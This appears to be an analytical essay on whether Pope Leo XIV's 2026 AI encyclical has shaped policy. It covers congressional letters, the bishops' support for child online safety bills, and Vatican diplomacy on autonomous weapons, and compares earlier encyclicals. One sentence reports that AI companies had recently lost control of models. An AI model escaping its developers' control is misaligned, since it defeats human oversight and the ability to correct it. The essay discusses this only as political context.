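Leo and Vance seem to agree about war but mean different things. Leo says in the encyclical that just war theory, which sets the conditions under which a war can be morally justified, "is now outdated" because people have better tools, such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness. Vance said he was glad, since new technologies mean that "you have to update 'just war' doctrine". Updating the doctrine would keep it in use, and Vance had appealed to it in April in the argument over Iran.

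Other officials were less friendly. President Trump called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax", and David Sacks objected to giving governments so much power over the technology. Anthony Granado, who represents the US bishops in meetings with politicians, nevertheless described an executive order as a turning point in the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*. The order asks companies to let the government examine models that might be a security risk. It is weak evidence of Leo's influence, because a government has its own reasons to want an early look at a model that could help someone attack it.

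### Khanna's letters to eight companies

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, praised the encyclical. In August 2026 he co-led a bipartisan delegation to the Vatican and spoke with Leo. He then wrote to the chief executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to his office's *Khanna Co-leads Delegation to Vatican, Discusses Ethical Framework for AI* (2026).

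In his letter to Meta, dated 13 August, Khanna (2026) reduces the encyclical to two principles. Human dignity requires a responsible human being to make the decisions that affect a person's life, for instance about health care, credit, jobs or public services. Equality requires that people share widely in the benefits of AI, and that control over algorithms and data not end up with a few companies. He then asks Meta three questions:

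1. What policies has it adopted that align with these principles?
2. How do the principles show in its decisions about product design, employment, accountability for algorithms, and access to AI?
3. Does it agree with Leo's emphasis on dignity and equality, and does it accept a social responsibility to uphold them?

Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. Three months later, none of the eight companies appeared to have published a reply. They did not have to respond, because Khanna was in the House minority and could not issue a subpoena. He wrote as the senior Democrat on a committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party and does not write technology laws.

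The questions are also easy to answer without revealing anything. A company could write that it cares about dignity, has a responsible AI policy and offers a free version of its chatbot. It would have more trouble evading a question that calls for a number, such as how many people its customers turned down for a loan or a job last year without anybody reading the file. Khanna complains in the letter about who controls data, but does not ask Meta who ought to control it. According to his press release, he wants the companies to explain how they will prevent mass unemployment, but he does not ask them that directly either.

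A letter like this can still be useful later. If Meta told Congress in writing that a person reviews every important decision, and a whistleblower then showed that nobody did, Khanna or his successors could quote the reply at a hearing.

### The bishops and the bills

The US bishops have done more practical work than any politician who praised the encyclical. In Congress, they have mainly backed the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require social media, video games, streaming services and messaging apps to add protections for users under 17 and give parents more control. It would also cover some chatbots and the software that recommends posts. According to the National Catholic Register, the bill had 76 co-sponsors from both parties in June 2026 but had been stuck in the Senate since 2025.

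Much of the dispute is about one provision, the "duty of care". Suppose a video app plays clips one after another automatically, and a thirteen-year-old watches until three in the morning. Under a duty of care, the company would have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm from this feature. Without one, it might satisfy the law by offering a parental control, even if her parents never find it. On 29 June, when the House was due to vote on its own package, which omitted the duty, the bishops' conference asked Catholics to tell their representatives to oppose the package, according to Catholic Culture's *USCCB issues urgent action alert on Kids Online Safety Act*.

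The bishops were right that the duty is the part of the bill most likely to change how companies design their products. But civil liberties groups have long objected that companies afraid of lawsuits will remove anything risky, including forums where depressed teenagers help one another. This objection is a milder form of Sacks's worry about censorship, and the bishops would need to answer it even if every member of Congress accepted Leo's view of childhood.

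*In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that more than a dozen bishops went to the Capitol on 16 September to ask for the bill and for wider limits on AI. Lawmakers were about to leave town until after the November elections, and the parties were moving apart. Some Republicans sided with Trump and wanted companies to regulate themselves, while some Democrats wanted new rules.

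Senators introduced the first version of the bill in 2022, and the Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, when Francis was pope, so the bill cannot owe its existence to Leo. The same is true of the jobs bill that Catholic lobbyists mention most, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025, and it was still before the Senate the following June. It would require employers to report the jobs they cut because of AI, but it would not stop them from making the cuts.

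Minnesota's bishops supported two bills in 2026. One, which requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open a social media account, became law. The other, which would have stopped minors from using chatbots for recreation, failed. Minnesota's constitution ends the regular session by mid-May, so legislators had almost certainly voted on both before Leo published the encyclical on May 25. The encyclical's effect in Minnesota has been modest. Legislative staff asked the Minnesota Catholic Conference's chaplain to lead a study group on it.

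The clearest effects are inside the Church. *Jesuits to Congress* (Desciak, 2026) reports that the Jesuits of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders on 2 June about the encyclical's implications for AI policy. In September the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) set up a task force on AI and described it as a response to Leo's appeal for cooperation (*U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence*, USCCB, 2026). Its chairman, Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose in Silicon Valley, says the bishops "don't know much" about technology but are learning quickly.

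In November the bishops also changed their investment rules, which other Catholic institutions use too. They will not invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person", according to Newsday's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026). The rule could lose a company investment. But nearly any company can claim to safeguard dignity, so the rule will have little effect until the bishops name one that fails to and sell their shares in it.

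### The Holy See and other governments

Leo can also make his case through diplomats. The Holy See, the Church's central government, has diplomatic relations with most states and observer status at the United Nations, so it can speak at meetings that other religions usually need an invitation to attend. In July 2026 Cardinal Parolin signed a message to the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva that quoted the encyclical and promised the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue", according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*. The message contained nothing that governments could object to and did not require them to act.

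The Vatican's diplomats are much more specific about autonomous weapons, as in their November paper for the Geneva talks. The Holy See is a full party to the UN convention on inhumane weapons, so it takes part in these talks on the same formal terms as the United States or Russia. But the parties decide by consensus, so one military power can block what the rest want. The Holy See has supported a ban on autonomous weapons since 2014, and Leo has made that policy more prominent.

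Several heads of government have responded to Pope Leo's encyclical, though not with policy decisions. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, read two paragraphs of it aloud at a press conference, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he would take it on his summer holiday, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, also engaged with it. Europe's main AI law, the EU's AI Act, dates from 2024, so the encyclical did not influence it, but officials could still use the encyclical when they interpret or revise the law.

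### Whether Leo wants a pause

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, people in Washington and Silicon Valley argued about whether to slow or stop AI development, and some commentators counted Pope Leo among those urging caution. Wysocki wrote that Leo had been talking about an "A.I. pause" long before. In *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*, Winfield wrote that Leo's encyclical had called for robust regulation and "a slowdown of the technology".

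Leo's own statements are more limited. In the encyclical he asks for politics that can slow things down, but he is defending slower adoption of AI, not slower training. When a journalist asked him on 28 September what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent a catastrophe, he said it was a problem "we need to sit down and talk about". He wanted political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to meet and consider what might be coming. He did not ask anybody to stop training models. The moratorium the Holy See has requested is on autonomous weapons.

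Perhaps for this reason, the best-known demand for a pause in those months seems to have owed little to Pope Leo. On 10 August, Vermont senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, beginning with recent cases in which their companies had lost control of a model. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026), he based his demand that they stop on their own published promises. This was sensible, because executives who aren't Catholic can ignore a pope but will find it awkward to disown their own company's promises. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on superintelligence, has praised the Vatican's moral leadership, but that is different from saying that Leo supports a pause.

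Before the encyclical came out, Matthew Harvey Sanders, who builds Catholic AI products, told Religion News Service that a pope who called for a halt to AI development would "basically just be wasting his time", because the United States and China are competing for military and economic advantage. He may be right that the call would fail, but popes regularly ask for ceasefires they do not expect to get. A better reason for caution is that Leo would have to say which models a pause covers, how long it lasts and who inspects the data centres. A pope has no special competence on these questions, and Catholics may disagree with him about them.

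A drawback of Leo's caution is that people can use the encyclical for opposite purposes. In *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defence scholar Benjamin Jensen argues that Leo correctly identifies the immediate threat as a "culture of power" rather than a sentient supercomputer, and that Washington spends too much effort on the supercomputer threat. But four months after the encyclical's release, Leo said people should take experts' fears of catastrophe seriously.

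### *Rerum Novarum* and the minimum wage

Soon after the encyclical was published, Elham Tabassi, who directs work on AI at the Brookings Institution, doubted that it would be "a driver for any sort of legislation". Only a few months have passed, so it is too early to tell whether she was right. Another Brookings commentary, *Pope Leo's moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight*, written before the encyclical, says it is unclear how Leo's remarks will affect governments but notes that 1.4 billion Catholics give him a platform unlike any other leader's. Two earlier encyclicals show what effect such a platform can have.

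In the decades after *Rerum Novarum* (1891), the usual example of religious teaching successfully influencing policy, many countries passed the kind of labour laws that Leo XIII had wanted. Most of these laws would probably have been passed anyway, because industrial workers were numerous, organised and increasingly able to vote. Britain had limited children's factory work since 1833, and Germany introduced insurance for sickness, accidents and old age in the 1880s, under a chancellor who had spent much of the previous decade fighting the Catholic Church. Protestant countries without much interest in papal teaching later passed similar laws.

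In some places we can trace the encyclical's influence through particular people. John Ryan, an American priest, used Leo XIII's argument about just wages in *A Living Wage* (1906). His former student Edwin O'Hara, also a priest, led a campaign in Oregon for a minimum wage law for women, which the state passed in 1913. O'Hara then chaired the commission that set the wages. A box manufacturer sued him, and the case reached the Supreme Court, which split evenly in 1917, leaving the law in force.

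The encyclical is linked to Oregon's minimum wage law, passed 22 years later, through a reader who built on it and a student. But Massachusetts had passed a weaker minimum wage law a year before Oregon, and seven other states passed one in 1913. Secular reformers campaigned for many of these laws, and they worked with O'Hara too. The encyclical did not cause the movement, but it gave it some capable leaders and an argument that Catholic voters respected.

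Religious influence is harder to judge in an Australian case. In 1907 a judge, Henry Higgins, had to decide what counted as a fair wage at a factory that made harvesting machines. He asked what a labourer needed to live in "frugal comfort", a phrase that also appears in the English translation of Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum*. Higgins was not a Catholic, and historians disagree about whether he took the idea from Leo. Many people wanted higher wages, but few would have chosen the words "frugal comfort", so the shared phrase is better evidence of influence than a shared conclusion would be. But Higgins could have picked up the phrase from newspapers or Catholic trade unionists without reading the encyclical.

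### *Laudato Si'* and climate opinion

Researchers have much better data on *Laudato Si'*, the June 2015 encyclical in which Francis asked for urgent action on climate change. Nan Li and colleagues (2016) compared telephone interviews with about 1,380 American adults just before its publication and about 1,370 just after. Fewer than a quarter of respondents had heard of it. Those who had were not more concerned about climate change overall, but they were more divided. Liberals who knew of the encyclical were more concerned than liberals who did not, while conservatives who knew of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who had heard of it tended to see Francis as less credible on climate change instead of changing their own views.

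This finding ought to worry Leo most, though the study does not prove that the encyclical divided people. People who follow the news closely are more likely to have heard of an encyclical, and they also tend to know what their party thinks. They might have been just as divided if Francis had not written it.

Other studies are more encouraging. After Francis visited the United States that September, Edward Maibach and colleagues found that 17 percent of Americans, and 35 percent of American Catholics, said he had influenced their views on global warming. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and Catholics may want to believe that they listen to the pope. Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem with an experiment on 1,212 Americans, in which they showed a randomly chosen group a photograph of Francis before asking about climate change. Those who saw it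 were more likely to consider climate change a moral issue, and the effect was stronger among Republicans.

This result and the finding on polarisation can both be true, because Republicans can learn what other Republicans think of the pope from weeks of news coverage but not from a photograph. The experiment also measured opinions only minutes later, and a legislator would want to know whether they last until an election.

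Francis also had little help from his American bishops. Sabrina Danielsen and colleagues (2021) examined 12,077 columns that bishops wrote for their diocesan publications between 2014 and 2019 and found that only 93, or 0.8 percent, mentioned climate change. Leo has already had more help from his bishops, who formed a task force, visited Congress and changed their investment rules within six months.

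Pope Leo also started with a less partisan subject than climate change was in 2015. Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, the Senate sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, are conservative Republicans, and few senators like them were sponsoring climate bills then. But if Trump keeps calling fears about AI a hoax and Leo keeps saying they are not, conservative Catholics may again have to choose between the Republican Party and the pope.

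A 2026 University of Pennsylvania study found that 65 percent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to the National Catholic Register. Pope Leo shares this popular view, but the finding does not show that he persuaded anyone of it. Researchers could test his influence by showing people one of his proposals, such as a share for patients in managing their health data, and attributing it to him for a randomly chosen half of them. If his name raised support by 15 points among Democrats and lowered it by 3 among Republicans, and the two groups were the same size, average support would rise by 6 points. A headline about that average would omit that he had made a bipartisan law harder to pass.

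### What politicians take up and what they leave

American politicians who cite the encyclical talk mostly about children and jobs, while governments discuss weapons with the Vatican at the UN. Patel's list of common ground between Leo and the populist right, published in the Washington Examiner, is typical. It covers children, meaningful work and resistance to the Chinese model of surveillance, and he names two bills on AI and minors. He admits that Leo's view of military AI differs sharply from the administration's, and that Leo's worry about concentrated wealth and power sits "uneasily" with deregulation. He thinks these disagreements need not be fatal if people remember the common ground.

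Politicians have barely addressed Leo's proposals on data ownership and limits to competition. Jensen is an example, even though he is sympathetic to Leo. He quotes Leo's demand that communities help oversee AI instead of passively receiving decisions made elsewhere, but his first recommendation is federal grants to help non-profit organisations build tests of how models perform. To fight the "new forms of slavery" that Leo condemns, he proposes tracing minerals through supply chains in which China uses exploited labour. Both policies may be excellent, but the tests would not give a tenant any say in how a city ranks her. Tracing minerals would also serve the competition with China, and Leo wants to free AI from that kind of rivalry.

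The simplest explanation is that politicians quote the pope where he agrees with them. They also have reasons to prefer some of his causes to others. Parents in every district worry about their children's phones, and a child safety law costs a few companies money without costing voters much. A law that gave patients a share in managing their data would take a valuable asset from well-organised companies and spread the benefit over millions of people who would each hardly notice. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake usually defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. The US government is an even stronger opponent of limits on competition, because it wants to stay ahead of China.

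Leo is partly responsible too. The bishops could support a child safety bill because one existed, with definitions and penalties. Politicians who like the principle of the universal destination of goods have nothing to sponsor until Catholic lawyers draft a law that specifies who would hold a city's housing records and who could refuse a company access to them. Some politicians may also have considered the idea and rejected it because they think, as ITIF does, that competition already protects people well enough.

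Even on the issues they have taken up, politicians tend to choose the less demanding part. Leo wants firms to prioritize protecting jobs, while Hawley and Warner would have them count the jobs lost. Khanna mentions the concentration of data but asks companies about their values.

### How influence would show itself

Policymakers who quote a religious leader may agree with him without having been influenced by him. For example, a senator who had supported a child safety bill since 2022 and started quoting Pope Leo in 2026 already held her position. Quoting him may still have gained the bill some votes. There would be evidence of this if colleagues who had opposed the bill gave the encyclical as their reason for changing sides, and stronger evidence if they lost a donor or the president's support by doing so.

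A new law could also contain an idea that was rare before May 2026 and that Leo had stated in detail. The best precedent is the word "subsidiarity", which hardly anyone would have used without the Catholic tradition. After Pius XI's encyclical of 1931, Christian Democratic politicians carried the principle into European politics, and in 1992 European governments wrote it into the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. But this took 61 years, and the treaty applies the principle to relations between the Union and its member states, so it does not protect a town against a company.

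For AI, the most useful records would be dated drafts. If one draft of a bill gave tenants no role in choosing a housing model, its sponsors then met the bishops' task force, and the next draft gave tenants a vote, we could reasonably credit the encyclical, especially if neither the industry nor the sponsors' party had asked for the change. The companies' replies to Khanna would also help if they named a product that someone had changed after reading Leo and described how it worked before.
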